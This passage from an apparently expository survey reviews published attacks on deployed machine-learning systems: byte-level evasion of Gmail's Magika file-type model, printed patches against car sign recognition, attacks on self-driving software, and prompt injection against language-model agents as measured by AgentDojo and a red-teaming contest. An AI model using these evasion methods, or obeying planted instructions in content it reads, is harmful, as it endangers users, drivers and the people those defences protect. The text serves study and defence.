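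Detectors run in sequence mainly to save computing time. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking signatures takes hundredths of a second, a model that examines the file without running it takes a fraction of a second, and running the program in a sandbox often takes several seconds. A system can therefore set two thresholds on that model's score, accepting files below the lower one, blocking those above the upper one and sending the rest to the sandbox.

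With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, an attacker who lowers a file's score from 0.95 to 0.5 only sends it to the sandbox. If the attacker lowers the score to 0.05, the file skips the sandbox. Raising the lower threshold to 0.3 would save computing time, but the attacker wouldn't have to lower the score as far. Ponte and colleagues found that the filtering that reduced computation in their own pipeline also made evasion easier. Training the later models only on files that the earlier stages passed on weakened robustness further, because it left less training data.

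### How Gmail chooses a scanner

Gmail also has to scan selectively, because its attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week and the best malware scanners are too expensive to run on all of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. Signatures catch known malware, file-type identifiers then determine each attachment's type, and a scanner for that type examines it more closely.

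One of the identifiers is Magika, a neural network that Google developed and released publicly. The version tested by Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (*Magika*, 2024) reads 512 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file and calculates a probability for each of 113 file types. It chooses the most probable type that meets a minimum confidence level, or gives a generic label such as "unknown" if none does.

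Magika improved Gmail's protection. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that it sends Gmail's Microsoft Office malware scanners several million files a day that they would not have received if Gmail had relied on older tools or file extensions. Removing Magika because attackers can fool it would therefore leave many ordinary malicious files without a specialised scan.

Misrouting a file is easier than fooling a specialised scanner. A PDF scanner looks for signs of malicious behaviour, so an attacker has to disguise that behaviour. To misroute the PDF, the attacker only has to make Magika classify it as another file type, and can leave the malicious part unchanged. Magika's developers also had not trained it to resist attacks, and it reads only 1,536 bytes of a large file. Changing five of those bytes alters about one in 300 of the bytes Magika reads, but only one in a million of the bytes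 in a 5 MB file.

Attackers exploited this kind of weakness before Magika existed. A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats, so a system that recognises only the harmless format may send it to the wrong scanner. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched public reports of cyberattacks and found 15 attacks that used polyglots and 30 different polyglot files. They also cite a test in which four commercial security products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs. They suspect that the products mistook the files for ordinary images, but could not confirm it.

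### From a wrong label to a delivered email

Nasr and colleagues start with an attacker who wants to get a finished malicious file past Gmail. They suspected that Gmail used the same version of Magika that Google had published. With the Gmail team's permission, they sent Gmail several samples. Its behaviour was consistent with their suspicion, so the attacker had white-box access to the deployed model.

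Their attack adapts a method designed for language models. It uses the gradient to find influential bytes, tries different values for them and keeps the change that most increases the model's error. The perturbation budget is the number of changed bytes. The table compares their main results.

| Test | Files | Attacker's knowledge | Bytes changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magika, validity ignored | 1,130 files of 113 types | Deployed weights | 5 | About 90% misclassified |
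| Magika, format preserved | Seven common formats | Deployed weights | 13 | 90% misclassified |
| Magika, transfer attack | The same 1,130 files | One surrogate model | 10 | 35% misclassified |
| Gmail as a whole | One PDF without its extension | Deployed weights | Not stated | Delivered |

The first row measures only how easily the attack changes Magika's output. Many of the altered files would no longer open, because the attack could overwrite bytes that identify the format or record the size of a section. Most of the test files were probably harmless. They came from Magika's own test set, and Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine flagged. This hardly matters for testing file-type identification, but it means the 90% is not a share of malware that escaped detection.

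For the format-preserving test, Nasr and colleagues changed only parts of a file that other programs ignore, such as comments and some names. They tested PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG and JavaScript files and Linux programs. With no limit on the number of changed bytes, the attack succeeded on every file. Office files needed the most changes. If these files came from the same test set, which has ten of each type, the result is based on only 70 files. They confirmed only for their proof-of-concept files that the malicious behaviour survived.

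The transfer attack shows how much having the exact weights helped the attacker. The surrogate had the same design as the target and similar training data, but its training started from different random values. With ten bytes changed, examples built on the surrogate fooled the target 35% of the time, while attacks using the deployed weights succeeded at least 90% of the time. However, an attacker can train several surrogates and look for changes that fool all of them. The success rate approached that of the white-box attack as the number of surrogates grew.

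None of these percentages is a delivery rate. The paper's abstract mentions the 13-byte result and sending malware over Gmail in the same sentence, which makes the two easy to confuse. The test of Gmail itself was a proof of concept with one malicious PDF, and it worked under special conditions:

- The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so that signatures would not catch it.
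- They removed the .pdf extension. Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to its PDF scanner, whatever Magika's answer, and it blocked files ending in .exe as soon as someone tried to attach them.
- They also had to fool traditional file-type tools, which Gmail uses alongside Magika.

Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account that the researchers controlled. This single delivery shows that an attack on the whole system was possible, but not how often it would work. The researchers' report does not compare this result with one for the same PDF without the changes aimed at Magika. They had chosen a file that other products missed, so Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it even without those changes. A larger test could send each file with and without the changes and compare how often Gmail delivers each version.

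Delivering the file also does not infect the recipient, who still has to open it. It opened in a PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but other systems may not recognize a file without an extension, and the attacker might then have to persuade the recipient to rename it. The simple rule about extensions did not stop the attack, but it forced the attacker to send a less convincing attachment.

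### The defence now in Gmail

The researchers then looked for a way to protect Gmail without making Magika much less accurate. The simplest idea was to use a different model in Gmail from the public one. They tried retraining with different random values, changing the network's design and reading slightly different parts of each file. All three made transfer attacks harder, but an attacker could recover much of the lost success by training more surrogate models. For example, a large collection of surrogates raised the success rate above 90% against a model that read different parts of the file.

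Adversarial training made Magika less accurate on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training examples had up to 10 changed bytes, and below 90% when they had up to 15. If the loss were the same on real Gmail attachments, a drop of two percentage points could mean 2 billion more wrong labels for every 100 billion files. The attack also worked again when it changed more bytes than the training had allowed for.

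The defence they chose scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. AES normally applies at least ten rounds of scrambling, but the system applies only one because more rounds hide the patterns Magika needs to recognise file types. The private model learns from bytes scrambled with Gmail's key. An attacker can train a surrogate with another key, but a change that fools the surrogate will produce a different input to the private model. The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file.

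Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against a well-equipped attacker who knows how it works and has similar training data, but lacks the key and the private model's weights. The attacker trains 512 surrogate models with different keys and searches for changes that fool all of them. When the attacker changed 50 bytes, only 20% of the examples fooled the protected model.

Training 512 surrogates takes a lot of computation. Fratantonio and colleagues needed almost seven days to train Magika on a computer with one powerful consumer graphics card. At that speed, training 512 models would take about five weeks on 100 such computers. Magika reached high accuracy early in its training, though, so an attacker might manage with much shorter runs.

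The 50 changed bytes are a much smaller obstacle. Nasr and colleagues say that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 changed bytes near the start of the file, and an attacker doesn't need to hide the changes from people. They also found that changing many bytes at random could still fool the protected model. The result is good evidence that the defence makes transfer attacks less efficient, but it does not set a limit on what an attacker can do. An attacker could also send several versions of a file. If each had an independent 20% chance of fooling Magika, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five versions succeeded, although it would still have to get past the rest of Gmail's pipeline.

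The test also leaves out attackers who learn from Gmail's responses. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that many queries, or access to the private weights and key, could defeat the defence. Such queries would be difficult for someone outside Google, because Gmail does not reveal Magika's output. If an email is delivered, Magika might have routed it to the wrong scanner, or the right scanner might have missed the malware.

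The researchers wanted to make Magika hard enough to attack that it was "no longer the weakest link" in Gmail's defences, not impossible to fool. Evtimov and colleagues recommend the same approach, which security engineers call increasing the work factor. This goal makes sense for a component like Magika because an attacker who can get malware through more easily in another way has no reason to train hundreds of surrogates. However, the study does not measure how hard those other ways are, so we can't tell from it whether Gmail has reached the goal.

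At least one simpler attack, which needs no gradients, works on the public version of Magika. Magika ignores most of a long file. Lagadec (2025), in *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*, exploited this with more than 1,000 malicious scripts, and Magika labelled all of them as plain text. The new defence scrambles the bytes that Magika reads but does not make it read more of the file, so it does not directly address this problem. But Lagadec did not test Gmail, where the extension rules and other file-type tools might still send a script to the right scanner.

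Lagadec recommends checking a file's extension as well as its contents. Operating systems usually choose a program by the extension, so an attacker who removes or changes it may also stop the file from opening as intended. Koch and colleagues suggest detecting polyglots and sending them to the scanners for every format they contain. This takes more computing time, but only for a small share of files.

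### What publishing the weights cost and gained

Publishing Magika's weights gave anyone white-box access to a model that Gmail was using. Outsiders rarely had such access in the survey by Grosse and colleagues. Evtimov and colleagues warned in 2020 that releasing a model's parameters allows strictly stronger attacks. Magika's developers also knew about the risk, and Fratantonio and colleagues mention that attackers could use the public model to find changes that fool it.

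The release also had benefits. By November 2025, people were downloading Magika more than a million times a month, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). VirusTotal uses it to help analyse malware. By the time of the 2024 paper, outside contributors had sent more than 100 problem reports and proposed changes. The downloads show how widely people use the tool, but these contributions are better evidence that openness can improve security.

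In July 2024, a GitHub user showed in one such report, *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples* (lebr0nli, 2024), that Magika could misclassify a working Linux program as an image with complete confidence. A maintainer replied that a newer version identified the file correctly and suggested adding the file to the project's tests. They also wrote that making Magika completely resistant to such attacks was "likely an impossible task".

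The Gmail study is weaker evidence for the benefits of openness. The researchers worked for Google and Google DeepMind, and several had helped develop Magika, so they could probably have studied the model even if it had stayed private. Still, the public release made it easier to show what an outsider could do and let outsiders such as Lagadec look for other weaknesses.

Much of the danger came from using the same weights in public and in Gmail. Google can avoid this by publishing one model and deploying another, as it did after the study. When Nasr and colleagues tested their defence, transfer attacks became much less successful, but 20% of the examples still fooled the protected model. They suspect that some of these were ordinary classification errors rather than transfer. The test therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that, with a defence like theirs, access to the public model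 gives an attacker no advantage against the private one.

Google's *Magika* project page still describes the tool as routing files for Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing, Google's service for warning people about dangerous websites and downloads. Google keeps the deployed model separate from the public one, which protects these services but makes outside testing less informative. Someone who finds an error in the public model can no longer assume that Gmail's private version makes the same mistake, and only Google can check directly.

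## Attacks on cameras and vehicles in the physical world

An attacker can choose the exact bytes that Gmail's file-type model reads, but someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign controls only the sticker. The pixels that reach the sign detector also depend on the light, the car's position and the camera, which change from one moment to the next.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

Distance alone greatly changes the input. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide is 15 pixels wide in the image at 50 metres, 75 at 10 metres and 150 at 5 metres. At 50 metres each pixel covers 5 cm of the sign, so finer details of a pattern blur together. From the side, the pattern looks narrower and skewed. Sunlight washes out its colours and shade darkens them. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and the camera adds noise, blur and compression.

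Any of these effects can spoil a change that PGD has fitted to one fixed photograph. Adversarial patches are patterns that an attacker prints and puts on or near an object. According to *REAP* (2023), a benchmark for realistic patches, past work that tested them on a computer often ignored noise and changes in lighting and pose, and assumed a square patch lined up with the edges of the image.

The usual solution is to optimise the pattern over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the pattern $p$ that minimises

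$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} A\big(M(T_k(x_k,p))\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is one of $N$ pictures of the scene, and $T_k$ inserts the pattern into that picture with a particular size, angle, brightness and blur. $M$ is the model, and $A$ is a loss that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. Because $T_k$ is differentiable, the attacker can adjust the printed colours step by step, much as PGD adjusts pixels.

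In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method in CARLA, a driving simulator. They drove through the chosen location several times to collect camera images, then used the camera's geometry to project the patch into each one. They also blurred the patch and varied its brightness, contrast and saturation. Their loss penalised colours that are hard to print and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

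The resulting patch made a simulated car stop in all three trials. A patch optimised without the colour and blur adjustments did not, and neither did random noise. This is good evidence that the adjustments matter, but the test did not include realistic lighting. The simulator's daylight bleached the patch, so the researchers turned off lighting effects on it, which made it show its colours as a screen would and as a paper patch in sunlight would not.

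The formula also favors patterns with good average performance, which can work very well from most distances but fail at a few. Those failures are a serious weakness for an attacker trying to hide a traffic sign.

### Three published attacks on four commercial cars

Many new cars use a camera behind the windscreen to recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. Until recently, researchers had tested printed attacks almost entirely on research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but say all four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

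Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that put stickers on a sign to hide it from a detector. All three had worked as transfer attacks on physical signs. The team built each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which represent the two main designs of object detector. The targets were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, car 2 recognised both, and cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limit signs. The five pairings of car and sign, with three attacks and two surrogates, gave 30 combinations. The team drove past the sign three times for each combination.

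Every car displayed every unaltered sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. A stop sign had to appear before the car passed it, and a speed limit as the car passed, because these cars show a new limit only once it applies.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
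| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect, and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were against car 2's recognition of stop signs, one with RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and the other with SIB built on YOLO v5. Each attack failed completely when built on the other surrogate.

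The published rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had by far the highest rate, and its developers had reported fooling a commercial car, but it failed in all 30 of its runs. RP2 had the lowest rate and was one of the two attacks that succeeded. An attacker who doesn't know which car will come past has poor odds of success. But the average is not reassuring for the owner of car 2, because an attacker who had tested the right sticker on the same model could expect it to work.

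The experiment has several limits:

- **Few runs.** Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. The overall result is firmer, since 84 of 90 runs failed, but one combination that never worked might work sometimes.
- **Low speed.** The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. The camera therefore had much more time to detect the sign than it would on a road, which probably made hiding it harder.
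- **Fair weather.** All the runs were on sunny afternoons in similar light. Rain or darkness could weaken the stickers, but could also make the sign harder to detect.
- **Reproduced attacks.** None of the original code was public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from their developers. Against the original research models, their versions of RP2 and FTE did about as well as the published ones (60.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5% and 98.8%), and their SIB did better (84.5%, compared with 60.5%). Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

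The 6.67% and 51.6% figures are also only roughly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This assumes that every car from five brands behaves like the one model they might have tested from each, so the figure is better read as a generous estimate than as a minimum.

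Finally, the test measured what appeared on the dashboard. A driver can still see a stop sign with stickers on it, so hiding the sign from the car's recognition system does more harm if the driver relies on the display or the car responds to signs by itself.

### How sign memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view, which may help explain the low success rate. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every trial, Cars 2, 3 and 4 treated the sign as present until they had passed that spot. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most. Car 1 did not retain the sign in any trial.

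Suppose a car has $n$ separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and that an attack succeeds at each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the car detects a real sign even once, it stores the sign and displays it at the right time. An attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed at all $n$ moments, which has probability

$$p\times p\times\dots\times p=p^n$$

An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs only one success, because the car stores the false sign too. As with repeated attempts from new accounts, the chance of at least one success is

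$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With ten moments, the difference is enormous:

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.9% | over 99.99% |

To have an even chance of hiding the sign, the attacker would need a 93.3% chance of success at each moment, compared with only 6.7% for faking one. A defence can defeat a hiding attack by restoring detection for a single moment, but to stop a false sign it has to work throughout the approach.

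Independence is doubtful here too, because consecutive frames look alike. In the extreme case, the sticker would either work throughout or not at all, and both probabilities would be $p$. The results from car 2 look more like this extreme. At 5 mph the car had roughly 20 one-second opportunities to detect the stop sign. If these were independent, the attack would have needed to succeed about 99% of the time at each one to have an even chance of succeeding in all three runs. More plausibly, those two stickers worked against that detector at every distance.

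Wang and colleagues turn the same reasoning into two metrics that researchers can calculate without a commercial car. They divide the detection distance $d$ into $n$ equal ranges and measure the share of frames $f_i$ in which the attack succeeds in range $i$. (Here $n$ counts distance ranges, not moments.) If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a sign, it has $d/(vt)$ opportunities to do so, or $d/(nvt)$ in each range. The success rates for hiding and for making a sign appear are then

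$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

They applied the first metric to the three hiding attacks, this time with white-box access to research models. They tested printed stop signs outdoors in six 5-metre distance ranges, and averaged the metric over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Success in the weakest range | SysHA |
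|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but it was less reliable at close range, which undermines the attack. Optimising for the average view allows such gaps, so an attacker who knew about the system's memory would do better to optimise for the worst view.

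SIB can also make false stop signs appear. Its SysAA was 87.6% with white-box access and 64.2% as a transfer attack, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding real ones. Faking a sign is so easy by this measure that a published refinement, which raised RP2's average success per frame from under 70% to over 80%, raised its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, so these figures are predictions. An attacker could get the same effect by putting up an ordinary stop sign.

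The metrics depend heavily on $t$, the time a car needs to store a sign, which nobody has measured precisely. The parked-car test showed only that one second is long enough. At 25 mph, a car covers one 5-metre range in about 0.45 seconds. The formula gives RP2 a success rate of 0.65% if $t$ is about 0.45 seconds, and about 10% if it is a full second.

Memory also cannot explain which cars resisted the attacks. All 18 attacks on Car 1 failed even though it has no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled, Car 2, does have it. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, which is a reasonable explanation for the gap between frame-by-frame scores and results over whole approaches. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own detectors probably matter at least as much.

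### From a wrong prediction to a wrong turn

A self-driving car's software turns camera images into a path and then into steering, throttle and brake commands. In an open-loop test, researchers compare the model's prediction with the correct answer while someone or something else drives. In a closed-loop test, the model's output controls the car, which changes the next image. The car may recover from an early error, or the error may put it in a position that leads to worse ones.

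In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues found that attacks could make a detector miss more than 70% of objects and still have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control, according to a summary in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026).

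Wong and colleagues looked for the components responsible for this kind of resistance. They attacked three unmodified driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition. They assumed that the attacker knew the image model's parameters but could not alter the GPS or any other input. They designed one patch to stop the car on a straight road and others to steer it into the opposite lane or make it miss a right turn.

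The stopping patch worked on all three programs. The steering patches changed the directions predicted by the TCP and NEAT models, but neither car left its lane. Both programs compare the model's planned path with the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards the GPS point if the two differ too much. Both also pass the path through a PID controller, a standard routine that calculates commands from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

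To find out which component had stopped the attack, Wong and colleagues switched off the GPS rules. TCP then left its lane, but NEAT still did not, probably because of its PID controller. The researchers also replaced each model's prediction with a constant left turn, which is more than any patch could achieve, and the GPS rules still kept both cars in their lanes. They calculate that these rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

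GPS can help with steering because it provides independent information about where the road goes. But it can't detect obstacles, which may be why nothing overruled the false command to stop. The tests covered one straight road and one turn, so they are better evidence of a mechanism than of how often attacks succeed. GPS rules can also cause driving errors when no one is attacking.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer programs in the same simulator, Transfuser and Interfuser, which use lidar (laser distance sensing) as well as cameras, but attacked only the camera images. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but commits each of these offences once scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42.

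Their most damaging attack imitated one that uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture.

| Frames blurred | Transfuser's driving score | Interfuser's driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.13 |
| Every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 |

The simulator produced 20 frames a second, so blurring every 11th frame affected fewer than two frames a second. Working lidar was not enough to protect either car. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits risky commands. Even without an attack, the same caution made Interfuser so slow that it ran out of time after 74.24% of the route.

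The other attacks gave erratic results. Under simulated electromagnetic interference, Interfuser scored 100 in three of nine settings, better than with no attack at all. Transfuser scored 100 when strong interference affected every fourth frame but only 21.6 when it affected every 11th. All the scores come from one route of 1,130 metres in heavy traffic, where a slight delay can determine whether the car meets a pedestrian, so differences of this size can be due to chance. The steady decline under blur is more convincing, although the researchers applied the blur in software and did not test whether someone at the roadside could aim enough sound at a moving car to cause that blur.

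Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks on a small wheeled robot that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second, using a camera and a neural network to choose its direction. They ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. On the robot's steering scale, the average deviation was 0.018 without an attack, 0.272 under FGSM, 0.419 under PGD, and 0.274 when a projector cast false lane lines on the floor.

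Only the projected lines were a physical attack. For FGSM and PGD, the attacker had already broken into the robot and was altering images inside its software. The limit on changes to each pixel was about 57 of 255 brightness steps, seven times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. PGD took ten steps, each one hundredth of that limit, so it could move a pixel from its random starting point by at most a tenth of the limit. Much of its effect may therefore have come from random noise. PGD also slowed processing, cutting the frame rate by 68.5%, which could itself have disturbed the steering.

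The projected lines are more relevant to real roads. They required no gradients or knowledge of the model, and produced about 15 times the normal steering deviation. In a sense the network worked correctly, because it followed lines that were visible on the floor. Nguyen and colleagues measured steering commands rather than the robot's path, so it is unclear how far the robot strayed. The robot had only one camera and lacked the GPS rules that protected TCP and NEAT.

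Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran three path-prediction models on a full-sized car, an Audi Q8, at three road junctions in Germany. The predicted end points were less than 10 cm off without an attack, but the error reached almost 8 metres under PGD, enough to put a car in another lane or off the road.

The Audi never moved off course, because the test was open-loop, meaning the predictions did not control the car. The attack edited the 97 numbers that the car's software passes to the model, rather than a camera image. These numbers include the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distances to nearby vehicles. This is a feature-space attack, so some of the edited inputs may describe impossible situations. Each number changed by at most 0.05, so the result does show that the models are very sensitive to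 small changes. But anyone able to rewrite those numbers inside a moving car could probably interfere with its controls more directly.

### Stripes that mislead depth cameras

A simpler kind of pattern exploits the way stereo cameras measure distance. These systems compare images from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one does, and the distance is

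$$Z=\frac{fB}{s}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the gap between the cameras and $s$ is the shift in pixels. To find $s$, the software has to match each part of one image to the same part of the other.

A repeating pattern has several equally good matches. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, the back of a van 30 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. Stripes that repeat every 15 cm on the van repeat every 5 pixels in each image, so shifts of 5, 10 and 15 pixels all match. The software may calculate the van's distance as 60, 30 or 20 metres.

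A team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the target vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small patch of the pattern in the right place could be enough.

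This attack avoids several of the problems that made the sign stickers fail. The pattern doesn't have to be designed for one neural network, and black and white stripes are easy to print and still work when the light changes. The attack is also more like faking a sign than hiding one, because a brief error is enough if the car brakes as soon as it detects a close obstacle. A system that waits for several consistent readings, or checks the distance with radar or lidar, would be harder to fool.

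The university's account does not give the attack's success rate, and the tests with a real vehicle took place at a controlled site. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same problem without an attacker, so manufacturers have a reason to fix it even if they consider sabotage unlikely. The team's defence for conventional algorithms recognises repeated patterns and keeps the software from choosing a wrong match. For AI systems, the team changed the models instead of just training them on more examples of stripes.

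### The noRecognition project

People trying to defeat surveillance cameras usually have the opposite aim, to go undetected. Bill Swearingen, founder of the security company SIXCYBER, spent a year developing noRecognition, a reinforcement-learning model (one that learns by trial and error) that generates patterns to defeat object detection. Bitdefender reports that the project ran 31 million tests. That many tests are practical only on a computer, where each takes a fraction of a second and no pattern has to be printed.

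The first public field test took place in August 2026 at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose licence plate readers are common on American streets. TechSpot quotes Swearingen as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective." Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, more cautiously describes promising results but "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

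One car passing one camera can show that an effect is possible, but cannot establish a success rate. Running 31 million simulated tests does not make up for errors in the simulation, because a pattern can become very well adapted to the simulated camera without working on a real one. Size is one likely problem. Fast Company Middle East reports that a pattern's exact size is critical to whether it works, but a pattern looks half as large at 20 metres as it does at 10. If a camera logs a car whenever its software recognises it in any frame, the pattern has to work in every frame as the car passes, just as a sticker has to hide a stop sign throughout a vehicle's approach.

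Even a perfect pattern would defeat only the software, because a person watching the recorded video could still see the car. The pattern could be useful against automatic logging of everyone who drives past, but much less useful against an investigator who already knows when and where to look, and who may even find a car covered in bold shapes more easily.

Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models to recognise them. The secrecy protects the patterns only while few people use them in public, because the cameras they are meant to defeat can record examples. It also prevents independent researchers from measuring how well the strongest patterns work on other cars, on other cameras and in poor light.

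## Attacks on deployed language models and agents

It is harder to tell whether an attack has worked on a language model than on a road-sign detector. A picture of a road sign has one correct label, but a language model writes free text, and many different answers to the same request may be acceptable. The attacker's wording doesn't have to look natural. A spammer has to keep the sales pitch readable, but instructions aimed at a model can be placed in a part of a web page that people don't read. Many language models also work as agents that can send emails, edit files or make payments, so a wrong output can become an action before anyone checks it.

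An agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and a list of tools, such as functions for searching an inbox or transferring money. It writes a command for one of the tools, and a program runs the command and returns the result to the model as more text. The user's request and a stranger's email therefore reach the model in much the same form. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

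### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In a prompt injection attack, the user is the victim of instructions that someone else planted, and may only have asked for a summary of new emails. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get content that the developer wants the model to refuse.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection need different kinds of access. A jailbreaker talks to the model directly, sees every answer and can try again. Someone who plants an instruction in an email may never learn what the agent did with it. Success is also easier to define for prompt injection, because a program can check whether the agent carried out an instruction such as sending money, whereas people often disagree about whether a jailbroken model's answer is harmful.

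### How AgentDojo scores an attack

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office suite with email, calendar and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each test has three parts:

1. **A user task**, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments.
2. **A planted instruction**, which states the attacker's goal and sits somewhere an outsider could realistically write, such as the body of an email.
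3. **A check on the result.** A short program inspects the simulated accounts and files afterwards to see whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 test cases. AgentDojo reports three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
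- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack has no harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero, and only its utility scores would show that it was useless. An incompetent agent can also look safe. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often accepted the planted instruction but failed to carry it out. To distinguish resistance to an attack from inability to carry it out, AgentDojo also gives agents the attacker's task as an ordinary request, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

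A fixed program is also safer for the check than a second language model that reads the transcript and decides who won, because a good enough injection could hijack that model too.

The 2024 results are mainly of historical interest, but they show what the design can measure. The best attack worked on GPT-4o in just under half of cases when it addressed the user and the model by their correct names. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. One defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside material, which lowered the rate to 7.5%. An agent that has chosen only a tool for reading email cannot send email, whatever instructions a message contains. In 17% of cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attacker's.

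Researchers still use AgentDojo, which by 2026 offered more than 900 pairs of tasks. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it goes. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties. This makes the test harder to pass for an agent that ignores every instruction that doesn't come from the user. Such an agent would also be less useful in practice.

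### A competition with 272,000 attempts

People competing for prizes are likely to find better attacks than AgentDojo's original ones, which were general-purpose messages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked agents based on 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

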